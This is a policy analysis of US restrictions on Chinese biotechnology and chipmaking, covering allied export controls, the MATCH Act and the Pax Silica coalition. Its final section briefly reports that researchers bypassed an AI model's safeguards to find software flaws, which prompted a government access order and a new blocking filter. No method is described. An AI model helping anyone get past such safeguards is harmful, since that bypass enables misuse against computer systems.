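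The ban will probably have little effect on American laboratories, most of which use Illumina's machines. It also won't stop anyone in Xinjiang from testing DNA. The Commerce Department addressed that more directly in 2020 and 2023 by putting several BGI units on the Entity List, which limited American sales to them.

### American investment in Chinese biotechnology

The Treasury already restricts American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and it received about 100 notifications of such investments in the programme's first 21 months. The *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026), proposed on 22 October, would add biotechnology. The proposal relies on the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which Congress passed in December 2025. The Act allows the Treasury to add technologies but does not require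 it to include biotechnology.

The proposed list is very broad. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), Americans could not invest in Chinese companies that use biological systems to produce dangerous toxins, explosives, medicines, vaccines or biofuels. The ban would cover a company that grows cells to make insulin, for example. The list also includes brain-computer interfaces and some manufacturing equipment.

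The type of deal matters as much as the technology. Owens and Bettelheim (2026) point out in *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* that the proposal covers buying shares, some lending and joint ventures, but doesn't mention licensing. Summit could therefore still license a drug like ivonescimab from Akeso. The rule might affect offshore spin-offs, according to China Economic Review's *US Treasury considers investment controls on Chinese biotech* (2026). In 2024, for example, Hengrui licensed several obesity drugs to a new American company, now called Kailera, and took a 19.9 percent stake in it, while American investors supplied the cash. Whether Americans can fund such deals will depend on how the final rule defines a Chinese company.

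If the aim is to slow China down, leaving out licensing leaves a large gap. Chinese companies signed licensing deals worth more than $130 billion with foreign partners in 2025, by the Chinese drug regulator's count, although most of the money depends on drugs meeting later goals. Moolenaar told the Treasury to cover licences that transfer money or know-how. *Pharma, biotechs push back on Trump's investment regulation* (Owens, 2026) reports that two former Trump officials at the America First Policy Institute wanted a broad definition of medicines but no limit on licensing.

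Moolenaar's plan for slowing China is more consistent because it targets licensing, where most of the money is. But American patients also get Chinese drugs through licensing, so his plan would do them the most harm.

### Laboratory instruments and genetic data

The measure most like the chip controls dates from January 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export two kinds of advanced laboratory instrument to China. One is a flow cytometer, which sends cells past a laser one at a time and measures dozens of features of each. The other is a mass spectrometer designed to identify whole proteins. Officials worried that these machines produce the large, detailed data sets that developers need to train AI models that design organisms, and that such models could have military uses.

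The reasoning is sound, but the instruments are a weaker chokepoint than AI chips because Chinese laboratories can use the machines they already own, measure fewer features at a time, or look for a Japanese or European supplier. The control might delay the most ambitious projects, and it would be more useful if other governments adopted it.

Limits on genetic data, by contrast, are mainly meant to protect Americans. A person can change a stolen password but not a stolen genome, which also reveals information about their relatives. The Justice Department's 2025 rule covers blood and tissue samples as well as data files, so an American company can't get around it by sending samples to a laboratory in Shenzhen for sequencing. The rule exempts clinical trials that the FDA regulates, including international ones. In June 2025 the FDA separately halted new trials that would send Americans' cells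 to China for genetic engineering.

These are good reasons to protect the data, but withholding it will hardly slow Chinese research. China has 1.4 billion people whose genomes its scientists can study, and since 2019 it has had strict rules of its own against foreigners collecting genetic samples there.

### What is in force

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| BIOSECURE Act | Law since December 2025, but the ban on contractors has not begun |
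| Pentagon listing of WuXi AppTec | Made in June 2026, and the company has promised to appeal |
| Import ban on BGI companies | In force since 29 October 2026 |
| COINS rule on biotechnology | Proposed, with a final rule due by 13 March 2027 |
| Licences for laboratory instruments | Required since January 2025 |
| Justice Department rule on genetic data | In force since April 2025 |

WilmerHale reported in late October that OMB had not yet published its list of companies of concern. The COINS rule won't apply to past investments, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*.

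Congress has further bills to consider. In August, Senators Pete Ricketts and Elissa Slotkin introduced one that would bring licensing deals under Treasury review (Bergeson, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”*). In October, Representative Sheri Biggs introduced three on Chinese dual-use technology (Bergeson, 2026, *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology in U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology*).

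### Whether the restrictions are worth their cost

Moolenaar made the broadest version of the security argument when he told the Treasury that the methods behind a cancer medicine, such as antibody engineering and gene therapy, "are the same capabilities that would enhance an adversary's bioweapons program". This is true of some methods, but China already has them and would still have them if every American investor left. The argument works better for specific transfers, such as an unusual toxin, a secret manufacturing process or a partnership with a military laboratory. Victor Bultó, who runs Novartis in the United States, suggested a rule along these lines that would ban investments involving controlled toxins and similar materials, and either exempt investments in other medicines or only require investors to report them.

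The supply argument is stronger, but the new measures address only part of the problem. WuXi has large competitors outside China, while some chemicals for old medicines come only from China and earn too little profit to attract new factories. The BIOSECURE Act does little about these chemicals. A hospital worried about losing its supply would gain more from a government stockpile or a promise to buy American ingredients at a fixed price.

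Drug companies say that under the COINS rule, European companies would take their place in China and Americans would get new medicines later. These claims weaken each other, because a Swiss company that invests in a promising Chinese cancer drug will want to sell it in the United States, where prices are highest, so American patients would probably still get it. But in that case the rule would cost American investors a good deal and barely slow China, as Pfizer's Jennifer Walton told the Treasury. The worst outcome for patients would be if a small Chinese company found no other investor and abandoned its drug. The Treasury acknowledges that restrictions could harm national security if they create "significant public health risks".

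Both camps have money at stake. Pfizer and Novartis gain from access to Chinese drugs. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee's Biotech Policy Recommendations* (2026) quotes Jason Kelly warning that the United States was "rapidly offshoring" biotechnology. Kelly runs Ginkgo Bioworks, which sells laboratory services and would benefit if American companies stopped using Chinese contractors.

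Critics of the administration also argue that its cuts to American research do more harm than any Chinese competitor. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the NIH's budget by about 40 percent, or roughly $18 billion a year. The biotechnology commission's $15 billion comes to only $3 billion a year. Congress rejected the cut, but the NIH still cancelled thousands of grants in 2025, and the health department ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

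In a 2025 study in *Science*, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues identified the grants that the NIH would probably not have funded with a budget 40 percent smaller. More than half of the drugs approved since 2000 had patents citing research from those grants. A citation doesn't prove that a drug would never have existed without the research, so fewer drugs would actually have been lost. Even so, a cut of that size would probably have set American biotechnology back much further than the BIOSECURE Act and the COINS rule are likely to set back China's.

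Congress has made much less progress on speeding up innovation. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *U.S. vs. China*, a scorecard from June 2026, lists bills for a national strategy, simpler regulation, an investment fund and better biological data. Nearly all of them had been introduced but not passed. Congress had provided $400 million for shared manufacturing plants in 2023 and 2024, but none of the three plants the programme had announced was operating.

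## The argument for restricting technology together with allies

American controls on chipmaking equipment have the same weakness as those on laboratory instruments, because a Chinese buyer can look for another supplier in Japan or Europe. Supporters of joint restrictions want all the countries that make the equipment to withhold it together. Their argument has four steps:

1. Companies in several countries supply the technology.
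2. When one government stops its companies from selling, companies elsewhere backfill, meaning that they make the sales instead.
3. Every country that worries about China's military benefits from denial, but each supplier bears the cost of its own lost sales.
4. The suppliers should therefore agree on common rules, since each would otherwise prefer to let the others make the sacrifice.

How many allies Washington needs depends on the product. Lam Research in California and Tokyo Electron in Japan sell competing machines for etching wafers, so a Chinese factory that can't buy from one can turn to the other. Restricting etching machines therefore requires the agreement of every country with a competent supplier. For the best lithography machines, Washington needs only the agreement of the Netherlands, where ASML is based. No American company makes advanced lithography machines, so ASML isn't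 replacing lost American sales when it ships one to Shanghai. A chip factory also needs every step of the process to work, so withholding one irreplaceable machine can stop advanced production even if all the other suppliers keep selling.

### A game with two suppliers

Suppose the United States and one ally both make a tool that China wants. If both sell it, each earns 3. If only one sells, it gets the whole market and earns 5, while the other gets 0. If neither sells, each gets a security benefit worth v. In the table, the first number in each pair is the American result.

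| | Ally sells | Ally refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **United States sells** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **United States refuses** | 0, 5 | v, v |

If v is 4, each country does better by selling whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other refuses, and 3 instead of 0 if the other sells. Both therefore sell and get 3, although both would prefer the 4 they could get by refusing together, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, neither has much reason to keep a promise to refuse, but governments deal with each other for years. A country that cheats gains 1 in the first year and, if the other responds by selling too, loses 1 in every later year. It does better by keeping its promise if it values each year's results at more than half of the previous year's.

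If v is 6, a country that expects the other to refuse will want to refuse as well, since 6 is more than 5. But it will still sell if it expects the other to sell. This is an assurance game, where the obstacle is doubt about the other side. If p is the probability that the ally will refuse, the United States should refuse when

6p > 5p + 3(1 − p), or p > 0.75.

Even a government that wants joint denial has to be more than 75 percent sure that its partner will also restrict the technology. Inspections and shared licensing records could raise its confidence above that level.

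Washington and its allies probably don't place equal value on denying China a technology. Suppose denial is worth 6 to Washington and 4 to an ally. If Washington refuses to sell, the ally gets 5 by selling or 4 by also refusing, so it sells and Washington gets 0. A payment of more than 1 for refusing, or a penalty of more than 1 for selling alone, would change the ally's choice. A payment of 1.5 from Washington would leave the ally with 5.5 and Washington with 4.5. A penalty of 1.5 would reduce the ally's gain from selling to 3.5, so it would refuse and get 4, while Washington would get the full 6.

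Washington gives up less by threatening a penalty, which it doesn't have to impose if the ally gives in. The ally ends up 1 better off than if both countries had gone on selling, but 1 worse off than when it was the only seller. Because Washington has usually restricted its own companies first, an allied government will naturally compare the result with being the only seller and feel that it has lost.

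### CoCom and what replaced it

The longest allied effort to restrict technology jointly was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies ran from Paris between 1950 and 1994. It eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear items and dual-use goods, including advanced computers, machine tools and chipmaking equipment. No member was supposed to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc without every other member's consent. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

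The CoCom embargo clearly made Western technology harder to get. Soviet intelligence ran a large operation to steal chipmaking equipment or buy it through front companies, which would have been pointless if Soviet factories could order it openly. It is much less clear how far the embargo held back Soviet electronics. Central planning also did a lot of damage, and Miller's *Chip War* puts much of the blame on the Soviet decision to copy Western chips, which guaranteed that the copies would be out of date.

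American aid helped hold the group together at first, since many members relied on the Marshall Plan. The Battle Act of 1951 required the president to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, though presidents preferred to grant exceptions. Members argued for decades about which goods to restrict. At Washington's insistence, the limits were stricter for China than for the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain unilaterally dropped the extra limits and others followed.

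In the best-known breach, in the 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape ship propellers very precisely, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms maker, supplied the computers to control them. Both companies told their governments that the equipment was of a simpler kind that CoCom allowed. An employee of a Japanese trading company revealed the sale in 1985. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find, although newer Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. In 1988 Congress punished both companies with bans on imports into the United States or on US government contracts.

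The first four propeller machines had sold for only about $17 million, so a small sale may have done the alliance considerable harm. Norwegian investigators also found that companies in other member countries had made similar sales. Common rules didn't remove the temptation to be the only seller, and CoCom relied on governments to police companies they wanted to succeed.

CoCom disbanded in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it two years later, is much weaker. Its 42 members agree on a list of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself whom to sell to, and no member can veto another's sale. China isn't a member, but Russia is, and it can block additions to the list because members decide by consensus. The Dutch government still uses the group to talk to other supplier countries, but the members seem very unlikely to agree on a new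 restriction aimed at Chinese chipmakers.

CoCom shows that governments can withhold technology together for decades. But its members gave up a small market to weaken a Soviet army stationed a few hundred kilometres from Bonn. China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to a question in the Dutch parliament, and no Chinese army threatens the Netherlands directly. The reward for selling is therefore higher than it was in the Cold War, and the security benefit of withholding is probably lower.

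### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

The United States restricted exports of its own chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, then spent months persuading the other main suppliers, Japan and the Netherlands, to follow. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's more advanced immersion machines. These are the best deep ultraviolet machines, and they print finer patterns by shining the light through a thin layer of water. The Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019.

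Neither country named China in its rules. The Dutch government told parliament in March 2023 that it would propose the controls to multilateral groups while already acting nationally and within the EU. It describes its export policy as country-neutral ("landenneutraal") and says it tries to disrupt the market as little as possible.

Persuasion succeeded, but the agreement came late. Chinese factories had nine months to buy the Japanese equipment and eleven to buy the Dutch machines, and ASML could keep shipping under existing licences until the end of 2023. A lithography machine can work for decades, so a year's delay in controls gives Chinese factories equipment they can use long afterwards.

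It also left gaps. In October 2023 the Commerce Department claimed authority over some older ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories because the machines contained American parts. The Dutch government took over licensing them a year later. ASML can still sell some immersion machines to China (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*).

### Whether allied companies replaced American sales

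*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, looked for backfill in monthly trade figures from January 2017 to August 2024. It covered 32 categories of chips, equipment and materials, and four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023. It used difference-in-differences to compare exports of controlled products to China with exports of other products and exports to other countries.

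American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent. American equipment exports did not change significantly, but equipment exports from the other suppliers rose by 66.2 percent, or about $11.45 billion a year. This implies that those suppliers had previously sold roughly $17 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the EU and 65 percent for Japan. It appeared about eight months after a new control and was much larger after the November 2023 round than after the October 2022 round. Only Taiwan sold less of both chips and equipment.

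These results fit the second step of the argument badly, although they look like strong support for it. American sales should have fallen if European companies had been taking them over. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that Chinese buyers were reacting to the possibility of tighter restrictions, which would mean they were stocking up. ASML said at the time that it was filling old Chinese orders it had been too busy to deliver. China was also building many factories for ordinary chips, which need foreign equipment that nobody had banned. That boom raised demand for this equipment in China but not elsewhere, so the comparison can't remove its effect.

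Trade categories are also broad, so one code can cover both a machine that American companies are barred from selling to China and a much older one that they can still sell there. The study therefore shows that allied companies sold far more equipment to China while the United States was tightening its controls, but not that this was the equipment the controls were meant to stop. A better test would follow individual Chinese factories and check whether they bought Japanese etching machines in place of American ones.

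An earlier study, *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China* (Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues, Hitotsubashi University, 2024), found that American exports of controlled products to China stayed level or rose from 2017 to 2021, relative to sales to other countries. Sales of transport equipment fell, but sales of machinery and precision instruments increased. The researchers identified controlled products by matching the American control list to detailed customs codes, partly with machine learning.

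The data stop ten months before the chip controls of October 2022, so this isn't evidence against those controls. It does show how little the earlier rules restricted. Even in 2022, only 0.72 percent of American exports to China, or $1.1 billion out of $153.8 billion, shipped under a Commerce Department licence. American firms lost so few sales that there was little for allied firms to replace.

### Persuasion, payment and pressure

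Washington can try to get allies to agree by persuading them that denying China the technology matters, by compensating them, or by extending its own rules to their companies.

Persuasion raises either v for the ally or the ally's confidence that others will join. It is enough when the ally already leans towards denial. It takes few resources and leaves the ally willing to enforce the agreed controls, which matters because Dutch customs officers, rather than American ones, inspect exports from the Netherlands. Persuasion can work, as it did for the 2023 controls, but it took most of a year.

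Compensation could be money for research, guaranteed orders from American chip factories, or relief from tariffs. It suits an ally that sees some benefit in denial but not enough to join without compensation. The United States has offered very little of it since the Marshall Plan, and in 2025 it raised tariffs on European and Japanese goods. Its closest substitute has been to exempt allies from pressure. When the Biden administration extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries whose own controls it considered good enough.

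The United States can penalise allied companies under the foreign direct product rule because their equipment usually contains American parts or software. If a company sells that equipment without a licence, Washington could fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology, as the newsletter ChinaTalk explains in *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Companies tend to comply even when their own governments have not agreed to any restrictions. Deseatnicov and colleagues cite research showing that Japan's exports of phones and related network equipment to China fell markedly after Washington tightened the rule against Huawei in August 2020.

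In April 2026, members of Congress introduced a bill that would make the threat automatic, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. As introduced, it gave allies 150 days to show progress in matching American controls, after which the Commerce Department would apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies. The secretary could allow more time for negotiation through a national security waiver (Center for a New American Security, 2026). The bill would have banned sales of all immersion machines to China. It would also have stopped foreign companies from supplying, servicing or advising any factory run by five Chinese chip companies, including Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker CXMT (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

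The ban on servicing could matter as much as the ban on sales. Lithography machines need maintenance and spare parts, and Chinese factories rely on foreign engineers for some of that work. A servicing ban would therefore reduce the output of machines China bought before 2023, which a sales ban can't do.

CNAS defends the threat with the same reasoning as the game. Restrictions work only if all the countries adopt them together, and none wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. With a common deadline, no government would have to go first, which is a good answer to an assurance problem. But for an ally that thinks the restrictions aren't worthwhile even when everyone joins, the deadline only sets the date when the penalty begins.

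The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. The text includes a softened MATCH Act, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told the reporters that the softened act would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy now. The bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Neither chamber had voted on the agreed text, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

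### The allies' objections

Allied governments had opposed the MATCH Act since the summer. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied in Washington in June and told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", as Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. In early December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) and The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

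Their most concrete complaint is that the losses would be unequal. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. That is about 0.7 percent of Dutch national income, but would be about 0.03 percent of America's. German companies would suffer too, because Zeiss makes ASML's lenses and mirrors and Trumpf makes its most powerful lasers.

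Supporters can reply that American toolmakers also get about a third of their revenue from China and have been under controls since 2022. The $9 billion figure also assumes that ASML would lose nearly all its sales there. ASML had already told investors to expect China's share of its revenue to fall to about 20 percent in 2026, and the AI boom has brought it many other customers. ASML would still lose some revenue, and the game implies that if denial is worth more to Washington than to The Hague, Washington should be willing to pay for part of that loss. The MATCH Act's supporters have proposed the penalty but no compensation.

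Allies also disagree with Washington about the threat. Chivvis and Hsia write that the United States can't expect allies to automatically equate their interests with its own. The Dutch government says it controls exports to prevent military use, avoid strategic dependence and protect Dutch technological leadership. None of these goals requires keeping China as far behind as possible. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said after the November meeting that European controls were effective, with "no leakage", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

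That is compatible with the 139 percent rise in European equipment exports, because the Commission's researchers counted lawful sales, while leakage refers to restricted goods that get through. The disagreement is instead over which sales should be lawful, and governments can settle it without sharing the same fears. A Dutch official worried about Chinese missiles and an American official worried about Chinese AI could both agree to keep a machine out of a factory that makes advanced processors. They will find it much harder to agree on a ban that also covers factories making chips for cars and washing machines.

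China can punish countries that join the restrictions, and small ones are easier targets. In March 2023 the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported that China had warned the Dutch cabinet over the ASML restrictions, and members of parliament demanded a response from the government. In a separate dispute in the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order within two months.

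A joint policy should reduce this danger, because China would have to punish all the suppliers at once and would lose more trade. The EU also has a law, in force since 2023, that lets it retaliate against economic coercion of a member state. But allies have reason to doubt that the United States would support them. In the rare-earth dispute of October 2025, Washington gave up its ownership rule in exchange for a pause in China's rare-earth controls. A Dutch minister might reasonably ask whether Washington would trade away American restrictions in the next crisis while the Dutch ones stayed in place.

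Many Europeans object most to the way the United States applies its controls to foreign companies. Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Chinese state media call the American practice long-arm jurisdiction, although China copied it in its 2025 rare-earth controls. A supporter quoted by the Office of Senator Kim replies that American controls fail if foreign toolmakers don't have to follow the same rules. The United States also has some claim to a say over these toolmakers' machines, since American engineers developed part of the technology inside them. The bill as introduced also gave allies a chance to write their own rules first.

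The United States has tried to control foreign companies' exports before. In June 1982 Ronald Reagan banned foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban in November. European governments could also order ASML to defy an American ban, but that would be much riskier, because all of ASML's machines depend on American parts, including those it sells to TSMC and Intel. Cutting ASML off from those parts completely would therefore hurt the American chip industry too.

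The Dutch parliament has warned Congress that the MATCH Act could weaken the technological advantage it is supposed to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). This could happen if foreign toolmakers replaced American parts to escape American rules. Doing so would take many years for extreme ultraviolet machines, since ASML's own plant in San Diego makes the light source. It would be easier for the older immersion machines, because the Japanese company Gigaphoton already makes a competing laser. The original bill would have banned these older machines outright, so pressure may weaken American control fastest over the machines Congress most wants to restrict.

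## The argument for building and sharing technology with allies

Allied governments that object to American limits on their exports may still want to build technology with the United States. When a coalition tries to withhold technology from a rival, one member can ruin the effort by selling to that rival. If allies instead supply one another with technology, materials, investment or access, the more likely cause of failure is that a member stops supplying something the others need.

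The argument for sharing has three premises:

1. No country holds the whole supply chain.
2. The allies' combined markets, capital and talent exceed China's.
3. Members will rely on one another if access is dependable.

The first premise is true of AI. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region has over 65 percent of the world market. But companies in these regions traded with each other long before any government proposed a coalition, so a coalition has to add something that ordinary trade doesn't. For example, it could pay for a rare-earth refinery that loses money in normal years, or guarantee supplies in a crisis.

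The second premise holds if national incomes are simply added together. In 2024 the United States had a GDP of about $29 trillion, the European Union $19 trillion and Japan $4 trillion, compared with about $19 trillion for China. But to combine these resources, allies need money and workers to cross borders. For example, a Dutch pension fund has to be willing to invest in an American chip plant, and an Indian engineer has to be able to get a visa to work there. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* recommends an agreement to let skilled workers move between member countries, which would reverse the recent direction of American visa policy.

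The third premise is the most doubtful, and the events of 2026 put it to the test.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica, the largest attempt at a technology-sharing coalition, in Washington on 12 December 2025. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* counts 25 signatories by August 2026, including the Gulf states Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), India, the EU, Germany and the Netherlands.

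Most members have something the others lack. Australia has minerals, the Gulf states have energy and money to invest, and the Netherlands has ASML. Oddly, though, Canada and Mexico are missing, and the Atlantic Council lists Taiwan, the home of TSMC, as a partner that hasn't signed.

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the Pax Silica declaration in full. The signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, from minerals and energy through chips and data centres to models and applications. They also want to coordinate on keeping sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". Pax Silica is therefore a sharing coalition with an element of restriction, although American officials say it is "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*.

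The Lithuanian government has published a milder version of the *Pax Silica Declaration*. It does not mention Trump or the countries of concern, and it uses "excessive dependencies" instead of "coercive dependencies". The passage on access is the same in both versions.

The declaration is not legally binding. A government that has promised to "endeavor" to provide access can still refuse it, and the text includes no budget, timetable or remedy for a member that loses access. Members' actual obligations come from other sources, such as trade agreements, grants and contracts between companies.

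Before signing on to the initiative, the European Commission planned to seek confirmation that the United States would guarantee EU access to advanced chips without export restrictions, according to Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission*. Euronews (2026) reports that France and several other countries asked whether the initiative would limit the EU's freedom to set its own rules, while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported joining. The Commission signed on 25 June 2026, shortly after adopting a package of measures to strengthen Europe's own technology.

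French critics called Pax Silica colonisation. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* explains the opposite view, that Europe makes too few advanced chips to act alone and can at least influence the rules as a member. That is a good reason to take part, but members have few rules to influence because the declaration is non-binding.

At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which is also non-binding. The signatories support regulation that encourages innovation, plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will "explore opportunities" to export AI systems together. Bahrain signed the statement but does not belong to Pax Silica.

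Funding has been modest so far. The United States committed $50 million to PaxPass, a platform for speeding AI-related goods through customs, starting in Panama, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, puts the request to Congress at $50 billion. This is probably an error, since it is nearly as much as the CHIPS and Science Act provided for chipmaking and research.

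American officials have also announced a training scheme with Stanford University and plans for industrial zones in the Philippines and Kazakhstan. A proposed investment fund would draw on SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE. Bean supports Pax Silica but found "few tangible outcomes to date" and wanted to see investments, mineral purchase contracts or construction by its first anniversary in December 2026.

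### The American AI export programme

Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports created a programme with a more commercial purpose. A group of companies proposes a complete package for a foreign market, including chips, data-centre services, models, security and applications. If the Commerce Department selects the package, the government helps the group sell it, for example with loans or loan guarantees.

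Pax Silica members get a "concierge" service to help them buy these products, but the Atlantic Council finds that non-American companies seem to be ineligible to help supply the products. Under that rule, the French developer Mistral couldn't put its model into a package for Morocco. In February 2026, a White House official announced a National Champions Initiative to bring in companies from partner countries, but the Commerce Department's guidance the following month didn't mention it.

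The Elcano Royal Institute distinguishes allies, which help to build the technology, from clients, which buy it on terms that Washington sets. By that standard, the export programme treats even close allies as clients. The EU's trade agreement with the United States is somewhat similar, since it includes a plan to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

There is at least one large joint project, Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi that the two governments announced in May 2025, seven months before Pax Silica began. The partners are the Emirati company G42, SoftBank, and the American companies OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) gives its capacity as one gigawatt, with 200 megawatts planned for 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that 100,000 advanced chips need 130 to 180 megawatts,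 so 200 megawatts could power between 110,000 and 150,000 of them.

In return, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. G42 has also offered to show continuously where its American chips are and who is using them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. This is the most promising idea to come out of the coalition so far, because a partner that can prove its chips haven't gone to China has a much stronger claim to dependable access.

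### Allied biotechnology

In its 2025 report, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology asked Congress to let the State Department use an international technology fund for biotechnology too. Congress had created the fund for chips and telecommunications. The commission also wanted allies to share biological data and combine their purchasing.

Most allies have far fewer people than China, but they could pool their data to build larger data sets for biological AI models. They would first have to agree on privacy rules, which the EU and the United States have argued about for more than a decade. By combining their orders, allies could also persuade a company to build a plant that one country's orders wouldn't support, such as a factory for the chemicals in old antibiotics.

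Governments have mostly set up forums for discussion. In June 2024, the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and India formed the Biopharma Coalition to compare their drug supply chains. An older arrangement between the United States and the EU has done more practical good. Since 2019, it has allowed their regulators to rely on each other's inspections of most drug factories, so a manufacturer in Ireland doesn't need separate inspections from each.

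Companies have built more than governments have. Fujifilm of Japan opened a large plant for antibody drugs in North Carolina in 2025, and the American company Regeneron signed a ten-year contract there worth more than $3 billion. Samsung Biologics of South Korea agreed in December 2025 to buy a plant in Maryland for $280 million. Both plants give American drug companies an alternative to China's WuXi Biologics. Fujifilm chose its site in 2021, so it evidently did not need an allied coalition to persuade it to build there.

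### The June 2026 order on AI models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two shared an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for defending computer systems. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

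Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning and usually had no right to compensation. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, this was the first time a government had enforced export controls against the use of a running AI model.

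The government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic later found in tests that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If that is correct, the order kept allies from using a tool while doing little to stop an attacker. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government didn't publish evidence against it.

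Officials restored access in stages. On 26 June they allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). They lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks. Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to report serious misuse quickly.

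When the Commission signed up to a promise of access to the full stack at the Pax Silica summit on 25 June, no European could use Fable 5. In The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, a State Department representative said that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies ...". Jacob Helberg, the official who designed Pax Silica, said the government had been careful about releasing advanced models to protect friends and partners from attack.

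Helberg's argument is a good reason to delay a dangerous model, but it doesn't explain why this order, as written, would have shut out Britain's cyber defence agency while letting any American customer keep using Fable 5. If the danger was misuse, the government could have required better safeguards for everyone or kept access open for vetted defenders in allied countries.

The interruption was short, but it wasn't the only restriction. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A presidential order that June set up a regular process for reviewing the most advanced models before release. These reviews could make interruptions rarer by catching problems earlier, or they could make foreign access a routine subject of negotiation. Allies also have to consider American domestic politics.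 The Pentagon had been in a public dispute with Anthropic since early 2026, so a foreign customer couldn't easily tell how far the restrictions on Anthropic's models were about security.

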